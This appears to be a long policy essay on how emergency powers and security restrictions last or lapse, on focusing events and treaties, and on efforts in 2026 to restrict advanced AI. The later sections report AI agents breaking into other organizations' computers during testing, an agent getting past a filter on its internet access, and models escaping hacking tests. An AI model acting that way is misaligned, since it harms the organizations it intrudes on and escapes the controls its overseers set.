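In 2020, Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end the governor's emergency declaration, but the state's Supreme Court held that the vote had no effect without his signature. In May 2021, voters amended the state constitution to let the legislature end an emergency declaration without the governor's approval, and to make declarations expire after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes about AI, includes this limit among the examples in his writing for the Cato Institute.

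Legislators ended Pennsylvania's Covid-19 emergency the following month. In August they declined to extend the opioid overdose emergency, which the governor had renewed repeatedly since 2018. Overdoses were still killing about 5,000 Pennsylvanians a year. A strict time limit can therefore end an emergency declaration while the danger continues, although here the state could carry on much of the work under ordinary law.

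Legislators in 29 states proposed more than 100 measures to limit governors' emergency powers in 2023, and Delaware Public Media's *Gov. Meyer vetoes limit to governor's emergency orders* (2026) reports that most did not pass. Delaware's legislature voted unanimously to cap emergency orders at 180 days, but Governor Matt Meyer vetoed the bill in September 2026, saying it would cause a standoff "precisely when Delawareans need decisive action." Governors seldom agree to limit their own powers, and Pennsylvania's amendment succeeded partly because it went to the voters instead of the governor.

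### Powers that stayed

Congress tried to keep presidents' emergency powers from outlasting emergencies with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. According to The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now*, Senator Frank Church had warned that such powers were "like a loaded gun lying around the house". Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only issuing a brief notice.

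Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses. A Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made that unworkable, so Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and both times it failed to override his veto.

President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, after students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than 45 years later. More than 40 national emergencies are in force, and most support sanctions on foreigners. Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) summarizes Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin's argument that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks".

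In 2022, senators from both parties, including Sanders, backed a plan to end each new emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Four years later, *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) still urged Congress to begin enacting limits.

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, which it kept renewing. The National Security Agency secretly relied on one of those two to collect records of most Americans' phone calls.

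The public learned in June 2013 that the National Security Agency was using the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents to reporters. A federal oversight board later found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The law's expiry date helped because it forced Congress to vote, but earlier votes had left the programme in place while the public and many legislators didn't know how the agency was using the law.

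The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime secrecy about the bomb into peacetime law with no expiry date. Information about designing nuclear weapons or making their fuel was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and stayed secret until the government released it. This applied even to a private citizen working from public sources. In 1979 the government used the revised version of the law to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

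The secrecy law remains in force. Officials have released a great deal of information under it, but a government department still decides what to release. The law is the best precedent for a lasting restriction on dangerous knowledge, but it didn't prevent the Soviet Union from testing a bomb three years after Congress passed it.

### Why some measures ended

| Measure | Fixed expiry | Who felt the cost | Who wanted to keep it | Result |
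|---|---|---|---|---|
| State stay-at-home orders, 2020 | Usually, but governors could often renew | Nearly everyone, every day | Many health officials and worried voters | Over within weeks or months |
| National emergency over Covid-19 | Yearly, unless renewed | Few people directly, but it had become a symbol of the restrictions | Health agencies and hospitals that benefited from relaxed rules | Congress ended it in April 2023 |
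| National emergency over Iran | Yearly, unless renewed | Mainly Iranians and companies trading with them | Officials who run sanctions | In force since 1979 |
| Bulk collection of phone records | Yes, but Congress kept renewing the law | Almost nobody knew about it | The National Security Agency | Ended two years after the leak |
| Nuclear secrecy | None | Mainly scientists and historians | The agencies in charge of the secrets | In force since 1946 |

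Presidents declared the Covid-19 and Iran emergencies under the same Act, with the same expiry rule, but Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency after three years and left the Iran emergency in place for decades. An expiry date seems to do little unless somebody with influence wants the measure to end. Biologists, for example, had enough influence to persuade the National Institutes of Health to relax its rules on gene splicing.

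A simpler explanation is that Covid-19 became less dangerous, while terrorism and nuclear weapons remained threats. The measures against them may have lasted for that reason. This can't explain why the emergency declared over the hostages in Iran is still in force, when they were freed in 1981, or why the phone programme continued for years without clear results. But it weakens the claim that every old security law is an abuse.

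Even measures that people notice can last. American airports began making all passengers take off their shoes in 2006 and stopped only in 2025. Millions of voters disliked the rule, but no official wanted to be blamed if an attack followed its removal. These cases are all hand-picked, so they can suggest why measures last but not how often they do.

### A restriction meant to last

Some people want a halt to advanced AI that would have to last for decades. The public might not notice some forms of halt. But if a halt took away an AI system that people used at work every day, they would press for its return, and governments might give in before anyone knew how to make the technology safe. AI companies would press for an end to any restriction that cost them money, even if voters didn't notice it.

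The inspections used to enforce a halt could continue long after the halt ended, leaving a government with the surveillance but without the restriction that had reduced the danger. Few voters would notice if an agency monitored data centres or read researchers' messages to check that nobody was improving algorithms in secret, and the agency would have staff, secrets and a reason to continue. An article in Lawfare warns that even ordinary AI rules, such as California's SB 53, can linger because laws without an expiry clause tend to remain in force.

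Frequent votes on renewal would guard against this, but they would also make a long restriction more likely to lapse early. If each vote independently has a 95 percent chance of passing, a restriction that needs a vote every year has about a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty years. With a vote every five years, the chance is about 74 percent. Under Pennsylvania's 21-day rule, the restriction would face more than 500 votes in that time, and even if each had a 99 percent chance of passing, its chance of surviving them all would be only about 0.5 percent.

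With longer intervals, however, a restriction that turned out to be needless could stay in force for almost five years. The votes would also not be independent in practice, because renewal can become a routine that nobody questions, as it has with Iran.

### Frazier's limits on emergency powers over AI

In October 2026, Frazier warned in a Cato Institute essay that fear of AI could make it normal for officials to use emergency powers before any emergency had happened. Officials have already stretched old laws to cover AI. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 for the Korean War, to make AI companies report on their most powerful models. A Mercatus Center paper argues that parts of his order went beyond what the Act allows. In May, Frazier had argued in *The End of the AI Binary* (2026) that existing emergency laws gave the government no basis for vetting AI models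 before their release.

Frazier's first reform is an objective trigger, which would let officials use emergency powers only after a condition set in advance had been met. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers announce which dangerous abilities they test for and what result would require stronger security. A government could use the same thresholds as triggers, so that everyone knew beforehand what counted as an emergency.

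Strict triggers for emergency powers may delay action. In Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 214*, a discussion of state emergency laws, the legal scholar David Carrillo agreed that emergencies need definitions and time limits but said that both are very hard to write. In the early weeks of Covid-19, British infections doubled about every four days, and deaths followed infection by about 23 days. If the law had used a badly chosen trigger, such as a certain number of deaths, daily infections would have grown more than fiftyfold between the day the victims caught the virus and the day the government could act.

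A trigger based on what an AI system can do would allow earlier action than one based on harm, but tests can miss a dangerous ability, or a company can decline to run them. An ability also doesn't go away as an epidemic does, because once one model has crossed a threshold, developers will know how to build others that do the same. An emergency that lasted as long as the condition that triggered it might never end, so an objective trigger for AI needs a separate rule for ending the emergency.

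California's proposal of November 2026 relies more on officials' judgement. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state could shut down a model immediately if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court while it was in force. Officials would have to use the mildest measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Relying on judgement would allow faster action than a strict trigger, but officials and judges could disagree for a long time about whether the danger had passed.

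In 2004, after the September 11 attacks, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a compromise. A president could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then need a majority vote in Congress to continue for a couple of months, and a larger majority at each later renewal, rising to 80 percent. Such a rule would suit an emergency in which an escaped AI system had to be shut down that night, but not a halt meant to last for decades, because just over a fifth of legislators could end the halt by voting against renewal. A halt that long would require ordinary legislation or a treaty.

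## Whether restrictions have needed a disaster first

Ordinary laws and treaties take years to negotiate, and many people doubt that governments will restrict AI until something terrible happens. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, thinks the deadlock over international rules for AI will probably not break without a serious disruption. This should worry people who want restrictions to prevent extinction, because the first disaster could kill everyone.

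### How disasters change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for something, such as a crisis, that draws officials' attention to a neglected problem. Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, later made the idea precise enough to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his 1997 definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it either does harm or shows that harm could occur. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

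A disaster gives critics of existing policy an opening. Reporters show the damage, the people who used to run the field without interference have to defend themselves, and campaigners offer a solution they have often promoted for years. Campaigners have to act quickly because people lose interest as they learn what the solution would cost, so their opponents can gain by delaying. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that some groups try to widen the argument after such an event while others try to contain it.

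Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil on the coast of Alaska. Pictures of oil-soaked wildlife helped to end a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. It did no damage that could be photographed, and Americans were already bitterly divided over nuclear power.

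The theory explains past events better than it predicts future ones. Birkland calls events "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention one will get until afterwards. In a 2019 conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, he also criticized his earlier work as too mechanical. He now thinks an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but need not change anything. School shootings in the United States, for example, dominate the news but don't often change the law.

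For AI, the theory suggests that a sudden accident with identifiable victims would be more likely to lead to restrictions than a slow rise in fraud or unemployment, even if the slow harm were larger. The theory does not imply that those restrictions would be sensible.

### Having institutions ready

Chatham House studied three crises to find out when a crisis leads to lasting rules. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to act, and they understood how one bank's failure spreads to others. Governments then replaced a weak international forum with the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold. Regulators now score the largest banks on how badly their failure would hurt everyone else, and those that score above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and higher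 capital requirements.

In May 2017 the WannaCry virus locked the files of more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and forced hospitals to cancel operations. A lone researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web address. Britain then reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but hardly any international rules followed, because no international body was responsible for the problem.

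Covid-19 did far more harm than either, and Chatham House considers the response a failure that should not be repeated. The World Health Organization (WHO) could not enforce anything, governments blamed each other, and the public stopped trusting experts. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, people respect the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist.

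These conditions are plausible, but they remain untested because Chatham House drew them from the same few cases they explain. Covid-19 hurt every major power, which shows at least that shared harm isn't enough. Chatham House calls the response to the 2008 financial crisis a success largely because so much reform followed, though it acknowledges that poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

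Chernobyl, which Chatham House mentions only briefly, may best illustrate how preparation lets governments act quickly after a disaster. In September 1986, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two binding conventions, one requiring them to warn their neighbours of an accident and the other arranging help afterwards. They could move so fast because the IAEA gave them somewhere to negotiate and had already published guidelines on both subjects. The harder work of prevention took longer. A convention on the safety of the plants themselves took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

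### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that governments can act before a disaster. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

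Although nobody had yet observed any such loss, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays around the end of the 1970s. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, winds or the sun's activity had caused the loss.

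Scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. That same day, a research aircraft over Antarctica was collecting some of the measurements that scientists later used to link the hole to chlorine. Acting on the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, the signatories promised to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and to halve it by the late 1990s. In 1990, after the cause of the hole had been established, they agreed to stop using the main CFCs by 2000.

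The ozone hole was a potential focusing event by Birkland's definition, because it revealed possible harm, but it had no known victims and so wasn't a disaster. Its role in producing the treaty is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the delegates deliberately left it out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. The political scientist Karen Litfin thinks it nevertheless made them readier to take precautions. Such alarming news probably had some effect on them, but the talks had begun before the hole was reported, and the theory behind them was by then eleven years old.

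The economics were also unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the treaty was worth signing even if the theory had only a 0.6 percent chance of being right. Cass Sunstein points out that the same cuts would have brought the United States $1,373 billion in benefits even if no other country had joined. The United States therefore didn't need to trust its rivals before acting, unlike the two powers in the race to superintelligence.

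CFC manufacturers had fought regulation for years, but they had less to lose than it seemed. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. It had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were legal. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it endorsed international limits. American manufacturers also feared that without such limits, their government would restrict only them while European competitors kept selling CFCs.

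The leading AI companies would find it much harder to accept a limit. Frontier AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and they have no safe product that could replace it at a similar profit. Narrower systems that only design drugs or forecast the weather could preserve some of the benefits to the public, but little of the companies' expected earnings. But like the American manufacturers, AI companies may prefer a shared limit to a national one, because they have less to fear from a rule that also binds their competitors.

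The protocol also put economic pressure on countries to join by restricting members' trade in CFCs with those that hadn't. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and later a fund to pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

### A pandemic treaty that binds nobody yet

WHO's members began work on a pandemic treaty in December 2021. After 13 formal rounds of talks, they adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none. According to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025), Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia abstained, some out of concern for their sovereignty. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part.

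The agreement text published by WHO (2025) requires little of governments on prevention. Each country must develop plans for detecting new diseases, reducing their spread from animals and keeping laboratories safe, but only "subject to the availability of resources" and in line with its own laws. Members can later adopt non-binding guidelines on prevention. The agreement also gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

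The WHO Pandemic Agreement's firmest promise applies once a pandemic has started. Drug companies that join the scheme would sign binding contracts to offer WHO 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they are producing for the disease. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. In return, laboratories would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs.

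Governments left the details of this exchange to an annex, which they must adopt before any country can sign the agreement. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Governments missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March.

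The negotiators agree that another pandemic would be terrible but disagree about who would get the vaccines. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want researchers to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. Poorer countries object that nobody could then make a company share what it developed from the sequences. According to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, the African group wants countries or regions to keep control of their samples and data and release them only to manufacturers that have signed a benefit-sharing contract. An AI treaty could stall in the same way if countries without frontier companies asked what they would receive for helping to enforce it.

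American lawmakers also concentrated on the emergency. DeLeo and colleagues counted eleven Covid-19 laws that Congress passed between March and August 2020, including $2 trillion of economic relief, and none was meant to prevent another pandemic. Congress passed these laws early, while the disease was still spreading and members were working mostly from home. But DeLeo and colleagues also think Covid-19 was a poor focusing event because it spread over months instead of striking suddenly, it harmed people everywhere, and officials knew about it before the public did.

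Governments were quicker to amend the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. They adopted the amendments in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States rejected them. This supports Chatham House's advice, since strengthening rules that everyone already had was easier than creating new ones.

### Warnings that arrive gradually

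In 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna began a discussion about what the early failures over Covid-19 implied for AI. Many of her colleagues hoped that AI would become powerful gradually, because people could then learn from smaller failures, act on warnings and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna replied that the pandemic had offered the same three advantages and most governments had wasted them. They had not applied the lessons of SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003. They did not stock up on masks and tests in February, and as late as March articles were still comparing the virus to flu. She concluded that a gradual increase in AI's power might not be much safer unless institutions improved.

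One commentator replied that most governments had taken about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a danger that took years to develop. Engineers might also prevent dangerous AI from being built, whereas nobody can prevent all new diseases. The commentator also expected the causes of misbehaviour in AI to stay much the same as systems improved, so people would learn useful lessons from small failures. Others doubted that AI would bring fewer surprises than a pandemic, and pointed out that governments had failed in 2020 even at problems they understood.

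Another commentator thought Covid-19 resembled a sudden arrival of powerful AI more than a gradual one, because the virus played no part in people's lives until it upended them, while gradually improving AI would be obvious throughout the economy. Krakovna answered that familiarity might not help, because someone with a harmless household robot could take it as proof that the warnings were exaggerated. A more pessimistic commentator predicted that the danger would become a partisan issue and that a dangerous AI would easily find people to defend it.

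The reply about time is the strongest, but it holds only if governments would use the extra years. Covid-19 forced them to act because the death toll rose every day. A danger that grew for years without killing many people would give them more time but less reason to hurry, much like the threat of a pandemic before 2020, which they neglected.

### Public pressure without a disaster

Fear can sometimes lead voters to demand restrictions without a disaster. In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Nobody had used one in war for 35 years, but both sides were building new missiles, and after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, members of his administration talked carelessly about surviving a nuclear war. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York for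 this Nuclear Freeze. That year voters approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that had one on the ballot.

About seven in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze in polls. But in a May 1982 New York Times/CBS survey, support fell from 72 percent to about 30 percent if a freeze would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger, and it was lower still if either side could cheat without being caught.

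Congress behaved rather like the people in that survey. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 by 204 votes to 202. It passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149, after adding a condition that the freeze could lapse if weapons cuts did not follow. The resolution didn't bind the president, and three weeks later the House voted to release money for the new MX missile. The Senate set the freeze aside in October by 58 votes to 40. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported the freeze.

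Historians disagree about whether the campaign achieved anything. Lawrence Wittner argues that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan into serious negotiations, and that his advisers feared losing both the election and funding for new weapons. Beth Fischer gives more credit to Reagan's own alarm at how close the two countries had come to war in late 1983. Others credit his military build-up, or Gorbachev. The European protesters are more likely than the American ones to have influenced the 1987 missile treaty, because Reagan first proposed scrapping those missiles in November 1981, after huge marches in Europe and before the American campaign reached its peak. The freeze never happened, but the campaign probably had the much smaller effect of making it harder for Reagan to refuse to negotiate.

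### Polls on AI

Support for restricting AI looks as broad as support for the nuclear freeze did. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against unsafe AI, surveyed 2,000 Americans, and 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. In a British YouGov poll early that year, 60 percent favoured a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. In June 2025, 43 percent of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

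Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. Hardly anyone would choose to build something before it was proven safe if waiting had no downside, and the Future of Life Institute's question didn't mention one. In 2023 YouGov told Americans that more than a thousand technology leaders had called for a six-month pause because of "profound risks", and 69 percent supported one. Soon afterwards, the research group Rethink Priorities used more balanced wording and found 51 percent support.

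In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Support for rules thus stayed high when the drawback was vague. But in the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many of them might stop supporting a halt if they had to choose between it and staying ahead of China, as supporters of a nuclear freeze did when pollsters mentioned a Soviet advantage. It would be useful to poll people on that choice directly, and on whether they would give up an AI system they use every day.

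People can also support a restriction without caring much about it. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly any mentioned AI. Politicians risk little by ignoring voters who support a policy but choose candidates based on other issues. These polls all came before the AI incidents of 2026, which may have made the subject more urgent.

### The kind of event that moves governments

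Restrictions have not always needed a disaster first. Countries agreed to the ozone treaty in response to a measurable warning of harm that nobody had yet suffered. The closest equivalent for AI would be a test, open to outside scientists, in which a system reliably did something alarming. Such a result might persuade officials, but it would not produce images like the pictures of oil-soaked birds that moved Congress.

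Failing that, the most useful event would be one that people could see and trace to its cause, and that left governments able to respond. Castle Bravo's fallout was such an event, and the test ban still took nine years. An AI accident might be harder to trace, because a company could blame a careless user or a hacker. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could say who was responsible, but few people outside the industry saw any damage.

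Waiting for such an event is a gamble that it will come before a catastrophe nobody could recover from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year brings a 20 percent chance of an accident serious enough to change policy and a 2 percent chance of the catastrophe. The accident would come first about 91 percent of the time. If governments responded only to a more severe accident, with an annual chance of 5 percent, that would fall to about 71 percent. If they then needed five years to agree on a restriction, the chance of having it in place before the catastrophe would be about 65 percent. The annual danger from AI may well rise as systems improve, which would make waiting for a large accident even riskier.

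## How far restrictions on AI have got

The closest thing to such an event came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each admitted that AI systems being tested had broken into other organizations' computers without permission. Nobody was hurt. By the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had halted some of their work, six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence. But by early December, no country had set a legal limit on how capable an AI system may be.

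### Letters from scientists and staff

The first prominent demand for a halt came three years earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month. No leading company announced a pause, and in May Google said it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4.

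In October 2025 the Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk, but they signed neither of the Institute's appeals.

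According to Sanders, more than 1,000 scientists at the top AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026 (quoted in NDTV, *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail*, 2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. In September some employees went further and endorsed Sanders's bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

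Biologists who signed the 1974 letter on gene splicing promised to stop their own experiments, whereas employees of AI companies have mostly asked someone else to act. Employees can resign, as Jacob Coxon did, but the company decides what to build and can replace them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI described its first pause in *Path to Astra* (2026). For two weeks in August, it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, it began releasing Astra, its most capable model.

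The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would halt all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, such as other software. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a successor to Astra, planned for October, that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

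Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks. Stopping the tests was an obvious step because its models had escaped during them. But it is a strange kind of restraint, because the tests are meant to show how dangerous a model is, and a company that continues development without them knows less about what it is building.

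On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

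So his rivals readily matched the first step, which leaves everyone free to keep going. The second step would require them to give up much more, and it may also need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking American antitrust law.

### Laws, an accord and a bill

The strictest law in force is the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers, and it can also order a model off the European market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs a tenth of that size.

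American states require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Under all three laws, a company may train a more powerful model than any yet built, as long as it manages and reports on the risks as the law requires.

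The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
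3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also have to prevent their models from hacking into computer systems or getting into them by routes nobody intended, which shows what had alarmed the accord's drafters. Its signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. But none of the four layers requires a company to stop if its auditor finds something frightening. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common auditor or testing method.

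On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

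The officials came from a task force that Trump set up in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports that its stated job is to keep America ahead in "super intelligence". Trump's administration uses that term for AI in general, which makes its announcements sound more dramatic than they are. Trump maintains that nobody can slow AI development.

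Senator Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the day Astra came out, and presented it with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), his office cited the summer's break-ins as the reason for the bill. His office also complained that companies that had talked about pausing had taken no meaningful steps, which discounts OpenAI's August pause.

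Under the Sanders-Casar bill, companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

According to a summary quoted by MeriTalk, the bill's definition covers any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the day of Astra's release that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he is right, the ban might cover a product that people were already using. Blinding lasers were much easier to ban because no army depended on them. Casar also says the bill would immediately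 halt AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans, an ability the leading companies are working hard to achieve.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

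### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and agreed to start official talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the session reportedly planned for September as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. Biden's officials held one in Geneva in 2024.

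The preparations suggested little trust. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If each side mistakes the other's concern about safety for fear of losing, raising safety concerns may encourage the other side to go faster.

Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" when he visited the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted new curbs. The two governments then announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Xi asked for safeguards but not for slower development. China had signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, and commentators there predicted that American restrictions would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

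In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Six days later, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

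Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told other leaders there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The next day, back in Washington, he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for super intelligence, adding, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

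Bessent gave a separate account on television. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first rule would seem to forbid the guns on some warships that can already fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, while the second would probably allow them.

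The table separates what the governments put in writing from what officials said.

| Subject | Firmest form so far | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Statements by both governments in September, under different names | Whether either side will accept any limit |
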